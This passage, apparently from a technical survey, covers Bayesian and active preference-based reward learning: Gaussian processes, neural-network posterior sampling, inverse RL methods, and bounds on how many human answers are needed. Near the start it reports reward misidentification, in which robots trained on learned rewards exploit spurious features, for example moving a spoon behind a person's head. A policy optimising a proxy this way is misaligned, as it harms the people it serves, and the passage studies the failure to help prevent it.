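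Giving the network every available measurement can fail, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural network rewards for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons per task, labelled using a known reward function. The inputs contained everything needed to work out that function, along with irrelevant measurements. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

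| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two measures match while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed more irrelevant inputs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of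 failure "reward confusion". It compares it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

A posterior is useful when two listed features, such as speed and smoothness, always vary together in the queries. Many combinations of weights then fit the answers equally well, so the posterior stays wide, and information gain favours a question that separates the two features. Tien and colleagues recommend actively querying people to separate causes from correlates, but they trained point estimates, which don't represent this uncertainty. Bayesian learning can therefore handle confusion between listed features much better than a missing feature.

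### A probability distribution over functions

For rewards that curve, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues drop the weights and place the prior on the reward function itself. A Gaussian process prior treats the rewards of any finite set of trajectories as draws from a joint normal distribution. The average is zero, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two trajectories vary together. They use a version of

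k(A, B) = exp(−θ × squared distance between the features of A and B).

With speed as the only feature and θ = 10, the covariance between rewards is 0.90 for speeds of 0.5 and 0.6, 0.41 for 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.03 for 0.2 and 0.8. An answer about one trajectory is therefore much stronger evidence about similar trajectories than about distant ones. Since answers depend only on differences in reward, the learner also fixes the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero and adjusts the kernel to match.

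The next ingredient is a choice rule. In place of the Bradley–Terry model, Bıyık and colleagues use the probit model,

P(person prefers A) = Φ([R(A) − R(B)] / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the noise in the person's answers. The two models behave similarly. For a reward difference of 1, the probit model with σ = 1 gives 76%, and the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives 73%.

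Multiplying the normal prior by these probabilities gives a posterior that is no longer normal, so the learner uses the Laplace approximation:

1. Find the most probable set of rewards for all the trajectories shown so far. After N answers there are up to 2N of them.
2. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves at that peak.
3. Replace the posterior with the normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature.

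In matrix form, the resulting covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K is the prior covariance from the kernel and W is the curvature that the answers contribute.

The first step is easier because the posterior has a single peak, as it does for linear weights, even when the reward is a complicated function of speed. There is only one peak because Φ and the normal prior are both log-concave and each answer depends on the difference between two unknown rewards.

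The passenger in the earlier example, who likes moderate speeds, compares medium (0.5) with slow (0.2) and then with fast (0.8), and chooses medium both times. With θ = 10, σ = 1 and the reward of the medium trajectory fixed at zero, the Laplace approximation puts the rewards of the slow and fast trajectories at about −0.32 each, with a standard deviation of 0.82, down from 0.91 before the answers. The predicted probability that the passenger chooses medium over slow rises to 58%, whereas a linear reward would leave it at 50%.

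The method again chooses the next question by information gain, but it no longer needs to sample whole reward functions. The normal posterior gives the mean and variance of R(A) − R(B), and a formula turns them into an approximate gain. In the example, asking about medium and slow again would provide about 0.12 bits, while asking about slow and fast would provide about 0.23 because the passenger has not yet compared those two.

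### Simulations and a game of mini-golf

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, tested the method with up to 200 answers in simulations of driving (four features), tossing a capsule (two) and a swimming robot (ten). When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process learned better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in driving and tossing but was still behind after 200 answers on the ten-feature swimming task.

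Questions chosen by information gain also beat random ones, but the size of the advantage depends on the test set. Random controls mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car that creeps back and forth, so the experimenters selected a varied set of test trajectories. They note that random questions could look as good or even better with a less selective test set, because both the questions and the test would consist mostly of dull behaviour.

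In the user study, ten people gave each of the mini-golf robot's eight targets a different score from 2 to 9. Each person then answered 15 questions per method and 5 random test questions. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and participants rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Average rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
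| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05). The accuracy figures are rough because there were only 50 test answers in total. The game also suits the Gaussian process, since a linear reward cannot be highest at a middle value. Still, the final ratings suggest that the right kind of function can matter more than well-chosen questions, since the linear learner used information gain and produced the worst shots.

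### Where the Gaussian process runs out

For N answers, the standard calculation inverts a matrix with 2N rows. The time this takes grows roughly with the cube of N, so doubling the number of answers makes it take about eight times as long. At 150 answers the matrix has 300 rows, which a modern computer can invert easily. For the 92,858 comparisons in Gleave and Irving's training set, the matrix could have 185,716 rows and take about 276 gigabytes just to store.

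Bıyık and colleagues stopped at 200 answers because going further took too much computation. Since 200 answers produce only a 400-row matrix, much of that computation probably came from the search for questions. Their learner took about 83 seconds to choose each question because it considered every pair from a list of 1,000 trajectories, or roughly 500,000 pairs. A variant that always includes the current favourite trajectory considered only about 1,000 pairs and took 0.12 seconds. It found good trajectories quickly but learned the rest of the reward function poorly. To handle more answers, Bıyık and colleagues suggest building some of the data into the prior or using approximate Gaussian processes designed for large datasets.

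Extra features are a more serious problem when there are few answers. Each answer mainly informs the learner about similar trajectories, which become scarce as features are added. If each feature has five distinguishable levels, two features give 25 combinations, four give 625 and ten give almost 10 million. A smooth reward doesn't require an answer for every combination, but the method does slow down at ten features in the swimmer results. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features and say that using raw trajectories as input is often unrealistic.

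Somebody therefore still has to choose the features, and a Gaussian process can't account for a missing feature any more than a linear model can. Its uncertainty does grow at speeds far from those in the queries, whereas a linear reward extends in a straight line indefinitely. But if speed is the only feature, a smooth ride and a jerky ride at the same speed get the same reward, so the Gaussian process would make the same mistake about the motorway.

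Within these limits, the Gaussian process is a counterexample to part of Bıyık's explanation that his scheme was confined to a few parameters because it is fully Bayesian. His own thesis covers non-parametric rewards and includes this method. After 100 answers, a Gaussian process may be estimating 200 unknown rewards, yet its posterior is still easy to approximate. A Bayesian calculation can therefore be practical even with many unknowns. It is practical here because the kernel correlates the unknown rewards and each answer depends on a simple difference between two of them, which keeps the posterior to a single peak.

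## Why posterior sampling fails for neural network rewards

A Gaussian process is manageable because its posterior has a single peak. A neural network's posterior can have several, even though the queries, the Bradley–Terry model and Bayes' rule are the same. Drawing samples from this posterior is difficult, and it must be done again after every answer.

Take a network that scores a walking robot. At each time step it receives 17 measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, and passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units to produce one number, the reward for that step. The reward of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The weights and biases come to

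(17 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 1 + 1) = 5,377 parameters.

This is tiny for a neural network, but about a thousand times the three to six weights in Bıyık's linear experiments.

### Where the single peak goes

An even smaller network shows how the single peak disappears. It has one input, speed, and two hidden units that replace negative totals with zero. One unit computes max(0, speed − 0.5) and the other computes max(0, 0.5 − speed). With an output weight of −10 on each, the reward is

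R = −10 × |speed − 0.5|,

which suits a passenger who likes moderate speeds. Swapping the two units gives a different list of parameters but exactly the same reward function. Now average the two lists. The input weights of 1 and −1 cancel, the biases cancel too, and the averaged network gives every speed the same reward.

Suppose the passenger chooses a medium speed (0.5) over a slow one (0.2) or a fast one (0.8) ten times in a row. Both original settings give each answer a probability of 95%, and all ten together 62%. The averaged network gives each answer 50%, and all ten together less than 0.1%. With a standard normal prior on every parameter, the posterior density is about 180 times lower at the average than at either original setting. The posterior is therefore not log-concave, because a log-concave density can't be lower between two equally high points than at the points themselves.

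In the 5,377-parameter network, reordering the units within each hidden layer produces (64!)², or about 10¹⁷⁸, parameter settings that compute the same function. A random walk can visit only a negligible share of them.

This hardly matters for predictions. Information gain depends on the parameters only through the probabilities of the answers, and all copies of a reward function give the same probabilities. A sampler that found one copy of each plausible reward function, in the right proportions, would rank every question correctly.

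Posterior sampling causes problems when it misses reward functions that fit the human's answers but score behavior differently. For example, one network may fit the answers by rewarding speed, and another by rewarding an upright posture. A robot that walks slowly and upright would get a low reward from the first network and a high reward from the second. If the sampler finds only one of these networks, the learner will be overconfident in it and won't ask the question that would distinguish the two.

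### Small steps in many dimensions

Even a single peak would take a long time to explore at this size. Suppose the posterior were a standard normal distribution in every parameter, one of the easiest distributions to sample. A Metropolis–Hastings walk proposes a random step of typical size s in each of d parameters, which lowers the log density by about s²d/2 on average. For s = 0.5, the average drop is 0.5 with four reward weights, and the walk accepts many proposals. With 5,377 parameters, the average drop is 672, so the walk almost never moves.

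Shrinking s to about 0.014 restores the old acceptance rate. But a random walk needs four times as many steps to get twice as far, so covering the same distance with these smaller steps takes about 1,300 times as many.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a form of MCMC that copes better than a random walk because it uses the gradient of the posterior. It treats the current parameters as the position of a ball on a landscape where low ground means high probability. The sampler gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in many small "leapfrog" steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. Because the ball can travel far between pushes, successive samples are less alike than in a random walk. But each leapfrog step needs a gradient computed over all the training data, and the step size and path length have to be tuned. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural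 Networks* (2025) describes choosing them by hand as often infeasible, and more sensitive as networks grow.

### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern neural networks to learn what their posteriors look like. Their main experiments used one network that classifies small images and another that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They spread the computation over 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's processors for neural networks, and did not recommend running HMC at this scale in practice.

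*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a path length of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, because this length gives exact samples from a simple normal distribution. The image network had a prior variance of 1/5, which makes the path about 0.702 long. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps for the image network and 24,836 for the film-review network. Every step used the whole training set once, or one epoch. Running three chains of 290 samples on images in ten categories therefore took more than 60 million epochs, including 50 warm-up samples per chain.

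Larger steps would have required less computation, but they make the simulated path less accurate. In a test on the picture network, raising the step size tenfold cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains had explored the same posterior by comparing the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. A ratio near 1 means that a single chain covers about as much variety as several. For predicted probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases for pictures and 98% for reviews. For the weights, most ratios were small but some were very large, so the chains were in different parts of parameter space while making similar predictions. We would expect this pattern from the reordered copies.

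The peaks were also less isolated than the averaging example suggests. On a flat slice through three samples from one chain, the samples appeared to sit on separate peaks, yet the chain had moved between them. A dip on the straight line between two settings does not rule out a curved route around it. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the sampler could in theory have missed a region that holds most of the probability.

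### Approximating the posterior instead

A learner could avoid sampling by replacing the posterior with a normal distribution, as the Gaussian process method does. For the walking robot's network, this requires a mean for each of the 5,377 parameters and a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up 116 megabytes. An ordinary computer can invert this matrix in seconds, so the matrix's size doesn't prevent Bayesian learning for a network this small.

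However, as Zhou and Biyik point out, the size of the matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up four exabytes, enough to fill two million two-terabyte hard drives. Inverting it takes very roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about 30 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The least computationally demanding option is to drop the covariances. Mean-field variational inference fits one mean and one variance per parameter by gradient descent, so it only doubles the number of values to learn. But network parameters depend on each other, and separate variances cannot represent this. If a hidden unit like those in the speed example doubles its input weights and bias while its output weight halves, the reward function stays the same. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026)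 describes MCMC as more faithful to the true posterior than variational inference, but computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings.

Izmailov and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts lose by comparing them with their HMC samples. They tested an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and several versions of stochastic gradient MCMC, which computes each gradient from a small random part of the data and adds noise to the steps. The table gives results for classifying pictures into ten categories. The fourth column gives the total variation distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

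| Method | Accuracy | Same top category as HMC | Distance from HMC's probabilities | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC, best version | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC, basic version | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
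| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The ensemble came closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference did, although researchers usually class ensembles as non-Bayesian. Whether a method is classed as Bayesian is therefore a poor guide to how well it approximates the posterior.

The last column shows that when noise, blur and similar effects corrupted the pictures, the HMC reference did worse than all the approximations and about as badly as a single network. This matters for reward learning because an agent that maximises a learned reward will tend to find trajectories unlike those in the queries. Corrupted pictures are only loosely like unfamiliar trajectories, and a classifier with 40,960 labelled pictures is very different from a reward network with 100 answers. Still, the result counts against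 assuming that a more exact posterior is always safer.

### Sampling while the person waits

A reward learner that chooses its own questions needs a new posterior after every answer, or at least after every batch of answers, while an image classifier needs its posterior only once.

Samplers have become much faster since the HMC study. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) first train several networks by gradient descent and then start a chain from each, so the chains begin in probable regions. The method also omits the accept-or-reject test, because keeping the acceptance rate steady would require smaller steps as the number of parameters grows. Omitting the test introduces an error, which the method controls through the step size. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, including 50,000 for warm-up.

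Sommer and colleagues tested it on a bike-sharing dataset with a network of 5,426 parameters, only 49 more than the walking robot's network has. Sampling took less than 30 minutes, while a similar ensemble that used a self-tuning version of HMC took several hours.

At half an hour per answer, fifteen questions would take more than seven hours. The wait would probably be shorter with only a hundred answers, because sampling time in these tests grew roughly with the square of the amount of data. Sampling took about 40 seconds on the quickest of six benchmark tasks, with a smaller network. Bıyık and Sadigh's one-at-a-time learner already took longer than that per question, even with linear rewards.

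The learner can also reuse its old samples after each answer. One option is to multiply each sample's weight by the probability of the new answer under that sample. This works for a while, but an answer that provides one bit of information effectively removes half of the samples, so ten such answers would reduce 1,000 samples to about one. The learner can instead start new chains from the old samples, which helps for longer because a single answer usually changes the posterior only a little. However, this doesn't help the chains find a reward function that they missed the first time.

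The learner must then use the samples to score the candidate questions. If these are all the pairs from a list of 1,000 trajectories, each sampled network needs to score each trajectory only once, because the learner can reuse the score in every pair. With 1,000 samples, that still requires a million scores. A linear reward with four features needs four multiplications per score. The walking robot's network needs about 262,000 for a 50-step trajectory, or about 262 billion for all million scores, which a modern graphics card can handle quickly.

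Storing 1,000 samples of Gleave and Irving's 417-million-parameter reward model would take about 1.7 terabytes, compared with 22 megabytes for the same number of samples of the walking robot's network. Every candidate summary would also have to pass through all 1,000 copies.

### What has changed by 2026

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers' view of sampling is several years out of date. They say that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as the initial training, but now takes about as long once each chain has a good starting point. They collect results for image networks with 11 million, 22 million and 73 million parameters. For the largest, one measure of calibration error was 0.005 with sampling, compared with 0.014 for a method that averages the weights a network passes through during training.

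Another study in the same collection sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in the language model Llama 3. The sampled model scored 0.95 at detecting unfamiliar inputs, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training and 0.5 for guessing. Its loss on English text was slightly worse, at 4.40 instead of 4.20.

It is therefore now possible to sample the posterior of a network with a few thousand parameters. Bıyık's explanation for using only small reward functions fits the random-walk samplers he used much better than the samplers of 2026.

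Sommer and Rügamer advocate posterior sampling, and Sommer also led the work on the faster sampler, but they concede that nobody can guarantee the chains have converged within a realistic budget. They also concede that sampling billions of parameters is infeasible for most practitioners, and that making a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because every sample has to make its own. The extra computation is particularly bad for active learning, which needs predictions for every candidate question before the person sees even one.

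Their evidence also comes from supervised tasks with fixed datasets. They tabulate no results on whether the samples are good enough to pick useful questions after 20 or 100 comparisons. A sampler can improve average predictions and still miss the disagreement between plausible reward models that makes one question better than another.

### When every proposal contains a planning problem

Learning from demonstrations requires more computation than learning from comparisons. The learner can score a comparison by adding up the proposed rewards along two trajectories, but to score a demonstrated action it has to compute how good the alternatives were, including everything that could have followed them.

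Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually expresses this with Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. The probability that the person takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is the Bradley–Terry idea with more than two options and with Q-values in place of trajectory rewards.

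The original method, PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, takes a random walk through reward functions. Before it can accept or reject a proposed reward, it has to find the optimal behaviour under that reward and compute the Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this requirement as the most important of three obstacles. The other two are linear rewards and a finite set of states. In complex environments, finding the optimal behaviour means training an agent, which can easily take hours. At two hours per proposal, 5,000 proposals would take more than a year. They note that Brown and Niekum's 2019 method avoids this by using comparisons, though a person has to supply them.

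Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains two networks together by gradient descent. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other outputs Q-values that explain the demonstrated actions. A penalty keeps the two consistent, so the method never solves a separate planning problem.

The penalty relies on the fact that planning is much easier in reverse. Given the Q-values, the reward follows in one step:

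R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state).

If an action has a Q-value of 5, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Computing Q-values from rewards is harder because the best action in each state depends on the rewards in all the states that can follow.

AVRIL is fast, but its second network gives only a point estimate of the Q-values. Fixed Q-values imply fixed rewards, so the penalty narrows the reward distribution towards a single answer. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a grid of nine squares with one goal and one square to avoid, where AVRIL's posterior gave the true rewards of both squares extremely low probability.

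Their alternative, ValueWalk, uses HMC to sample Q-values and computes the reward for each sample with the formula above. The table gives the time per effective sample, which accounts for the correlation between neighbouring samples in a chain.

| Squares in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
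| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

PolicyWalk would take about 68 hours to draw 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid, and ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. Much of the gain comes from using gradients, but removing the planning problem makes sampling a further 24 times faster at that size, as the middle column shows.

ValueWalk is still slow, as MCMC methods usually are. On three simulated control tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole on a cart, training took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics card, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. Bajgar and colleagues see ValueWalk partly as a reference for checking faster methods.

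*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) presents QVIRL, which combines AVRIL's speed with a distribution over Q-values. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a kernel like the one in a Gaussian process determines how the Q-values vary together. The reward formula requires the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, which has no simple distribution, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution.

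They tested all three methods on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. Each method's policy maximises the average reward under its posterior. The return in the table is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best possible.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

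The calibration also affected the choice of questions. When the learner could pick the starting state of each new demonstration, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stalled after ten requests. QVIRL did worse than ValueWalk on unlikely but bad outcomes. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised each policy for the worst 10% of cases, QVIRL's policy averaged a return of 50 in those cases, compared with 62 for ValueWalk's.

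QVIRL can also learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that learns a point estimate. It needs no posterior over the network's parameters, because gradient descent finds one setting of the weights and the network's outputs describe a distribution over Q-values. This avoids both the reordered copies and the giant covariance matrix. But QVIRL's good calibration on small grids may not carry over to video games, where MCMC cannot supply a reference posterior to check it against.

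## How much a few answers can settle

Each two-way answer gives the learner at most one bit of information, even if a computer could calculate the exact posterior over a network's parameters instantly.

### Counting bits

Noise lowers that limit. If the person picks the option they prefer with probability p, an answer can reveal at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of the person's choice. An answer can reach this limit only if the question divides the learner's probability evenly.

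| How often the person picks the option they prefer | Most that one answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |

Learning four reward weights takes few bits. If their overall size is fixed, only their direction is unknown, and three numbers describe it. Narrowing each number to a tenth of its range takes 3 × log₂(10), or about 10 bits, and determines the direction to within roughly 0.1 radian (6 degrees). A more careful count divides the surface of a four-dimensional sphere by the size of a patch with that radius and gives about 12 bits. A person who always answered correctly could supply these in a dozen well-chosen answers, while someone who is right 80% of the time would need at least 44. Fifteen answers per person, as in Bıyık's studies, can determine the weights this precisely only if people pick their preferred option about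 97% of the time.

A learner can often get close to these minimum numbers. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies a learner that always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Under certain geometric conditions, this learner finds the right one of N candidates within a constant times log N questions, and a variant does the same with noisy answers.

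By the same arithmetic, learning the walking robot's network from a few answers looks hopeless. Learning one bit about each of its 5,377 parameters, such as whether it is positive or negative, would take 5,377 error-free answers, or 45 hours at half a minute each. If the person answering were right 80% of the time, it would take more than 19,000 answers.

### Why the parameter count misleads

This argument overestimates how many answers a network needs, because people have trained useful networks with far fewer. Katz and colleagues used 70 answers per driver to train a network with about 600 parameters, and Zhou and Biyik managed with 60 by restricting Bayesian inference to a small subspace of the network's parameters.

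Many parameter settings compute the same reward function, and many different reward functions rank trajectories in the same order. Reward learning therefore doesn't need to identify the parameters, so human answers don't have to supply one bit of information per parameter.

Suppose the learner only has to rank 1,000 trajectories. There are 1,000 factorial possible orders, so identifying one takes about 8,530 bits. This is also the most that a network with a billion parameters could require, because the ranking is all the learner has to find. A weighted sum of four features can produce only a tiny share of these orders. For each pair of trajectories, a plane separates the weights that favour one from those that favour the other. The roughly 500,000 planes divide the space of weights into at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ regions, each corresponding to one order, so identifying the order takes about 55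 bits.

The prior can shrink the problem much further. If it puts nearly all its probability on 1,000 distinguishable reward functions, ten error-free, well-chosen answers are enough, no matter how many parameters the network has. The number of answers needed therefore depends on the reward model's effective complexity, which is how many distinguishable reward functions the prior leaves open and how evenly it spreads probability over them.

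### What the answers leave to the prior

Averaged over the possible answers, N two-way answers can reduce the entropy of the posterior by at most N bits. For a normal distribution, halving the spread in one direction reduces the entropy by one bit. Sixty answers could therefore halve the spread in 60 directions of the robot network's parameter space, and the spread in the other 5,317 would be the same as in the prior. In that sense, the posterior stays close to the prior even if it is computed exactly.

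With few answers, the network's predictions about unfamiliar trajectories come mostly from the prior. The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero. Reversing the signs of a network's output weights reverses its preferences, and this prior makes both versions equally likely. Before the first answer, the learner therefore gives a 50% chance that the person prefers a walking robot to one that falls over, and the same for every other pair. The prior favours some shapes of function over others, but it contains no information about what people want from a walking robot.

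A list of hand-picked features is a much more informative prior, because it rules out any reward that depends on something else. This is why fifteen answers can narrow down four feature weights so much. Earlier training on text plays a similar role for Gleave and Irving's summary model. A network that starts from random weights has neither hand-picked features nor earlier training, and a better sampler would not provide either.

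### Bounds on the number of questions

Theorists have tried to prove how many questions it takes to learn a reward function from a given class. They usually measure the complexity of the class by its eluder dimension. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of trajectories and the reward of each. A new trajectory is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier ones and still disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is independent of those before it.

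*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes this as the number of mistakes a learner makes, in the worst case, before it identifies the function. For a weighted sum of d features, the number is about d, because the rewards of d suitably different trajectories determine all the others. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, but this changes little in the linear case. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives a bound of d times a logarithm for linear models of preference.

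Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, turn the measure into a number of questions. Their teacher labels single actions as good or bad, so the result does not directly cover comparisons of trajectories. The learner always asks about the action on which the functions that still fit disagree most. For a class of complexity d, these disagreements add up to no more than about d√K over K questions. Since the largest disagreement never grows, it is at most about d/√K by then, and it falls below a threshold Δ once

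K ≈ d² / Δ².

Here Δ is how far the teacher's accuracy is guaranteed to exceed 50%. Once the disagreement is smaller than Δ, the learner can label every action in its pool correctly. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time has Δ = 0.3, so a class of complexity 4 needs on the order of 178 questions per time step, times a constant and logarithmic factors.

That is far above the 44 answers in the bit count for four weights, although the two tasks differ. It also rests on strong assumptions:

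- The class contains a function that matches the teacher's behaviour exactly, which rules out misspecification.
- The teacher beats a coin toss by more than Δ on every action, so there are no near-ties.
- The class has a bounded eluder dimension, and a limited number of functions can approximate all the others.

In a small simulation with a linear reward, Kong and Yang needed about 70 chosen questions to reach a policy that 200 randomly chosen ones would otherwise have produced. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

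The last assumption is the difficult one for neural networks. Kong and Yang list linear functions, generalized linear functions and bounded-degree polynomials as classes that satisfy it. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) adds kernel functions, the kind Gaussian processes use, but neither paper lists neural networks.

A reward model's parameter count can underestimate its eluder dimension as well as overestimate it. Suppose trajectories have two features, and ten of them lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A single hidden unit computes the reward as max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − b). If the weights form a unit vector pointing at one trajectory and b is 0.81, that trajectory gets a reward of 0.19 and the other nine get zero. After seeing nine zeros, the learner still can't tell whether the tenth reward is 0.19 or zero. The model has only three parameters,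 but its eluder dimension is at least ten for differences smaller than 0.19.

Recent theory still assumes a finite eluder dimension. *OPRIDE* (2026) requires it, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) generalises the definition so that disagreement on past questions and on new ones can use different measures. For networks, the theory doesn't guarantee that a few answers are enough, but a large eluder dimension doesn't prove that many are needed. It describes the worst function in the class, and a Bayesian learner whose prior makes isolated spikes improbable may do much better.

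The number of questions needed also depends on the person's actual reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) considers a learner that only has to identify which option the person prefers in each pair from a fixed list. It can stop asking about a pair once it is confident which option is preferred, even if the size of the reward difference is still very uncertain. In the paper's example, each of d pairs depends on a different weight, and the reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. A learner that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² questions, while one that concentrates on undecided pairs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 15 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,500 questions against 115, leaving out constants and logarithms. The paper's guarantees assume a linear model that fits the person exactly.

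### A simulation with eight outcomes

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) measured how many queries a more flexible reward needs. Their method is for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where the person must try each new setting before comparing it with the previous one. They allow two minutes per query. The reward depends on eight measured outcomes, and the learner models it with an approximate Gaussian process.

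They simulated 30 users, each with a reward drawn from the same kind of Gaussian process and scaled to run from 0 to 1. The settings, the measurements and the users' judgements were all noisy. A user picked the worse option 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02, 7.9% at a difference of 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08. The table shows how many queries the learner needed before it mispredicted only 10% of preferences on a test set of easy and hard pairs.

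| How the learner chose queries | Queries needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Their own acquisition function, Boundary Lookahead, predicts the outcome and the answer for each possible setting, then estimates how much this would reduce uncertainty across a set of undecided comparisons. Information gain scores only the comparison at hand. With more outcomes, information gain lost its advantage, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favors queries in regions with little data, where the sampled rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. Networks may have the same problem, since their posteriors probably have many such regions.

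Even the best method needed 413 queries, far more than "few" usually means in robotics. But the number depends heavily on how much precision the task requires. On test pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 queries. Many of the other queries went towards near-ties, where a mistake matters little to the user. A linear reward never reached 10% error on the mixed test set, so a simpler model would not have solved the problem.

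The simulation also directly tests whether the number of parameters matters. Park and Collins replaced the users' rewards with random neural networks that had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 4,800 parameters. After 1,000 queries the error was 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for users who matched the learner's assumptions. A thousand two-way answers can't determine 4,800 parameters, but they were enough to predict most of the preferences. But these random networks were fairly smooth functions of eight relevant outcomes, and the learner was still a Gaussian process. A network that takes raw joint angles as input must first learn which outcomes are relevant.

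Leaving out an outcome that mattered to the user raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only modestly. Park and Collins therefore advise keeping any feature that might matter. They have not yet tried the method on people.

### Learning only enough to act well

If learning takes many questions because it aims for precision, a learner can ask fewer by giving up the precision it doesn't need. Choosing the best of 1,000 policies takes about 10 bits of information, regardless of the reward model's size.

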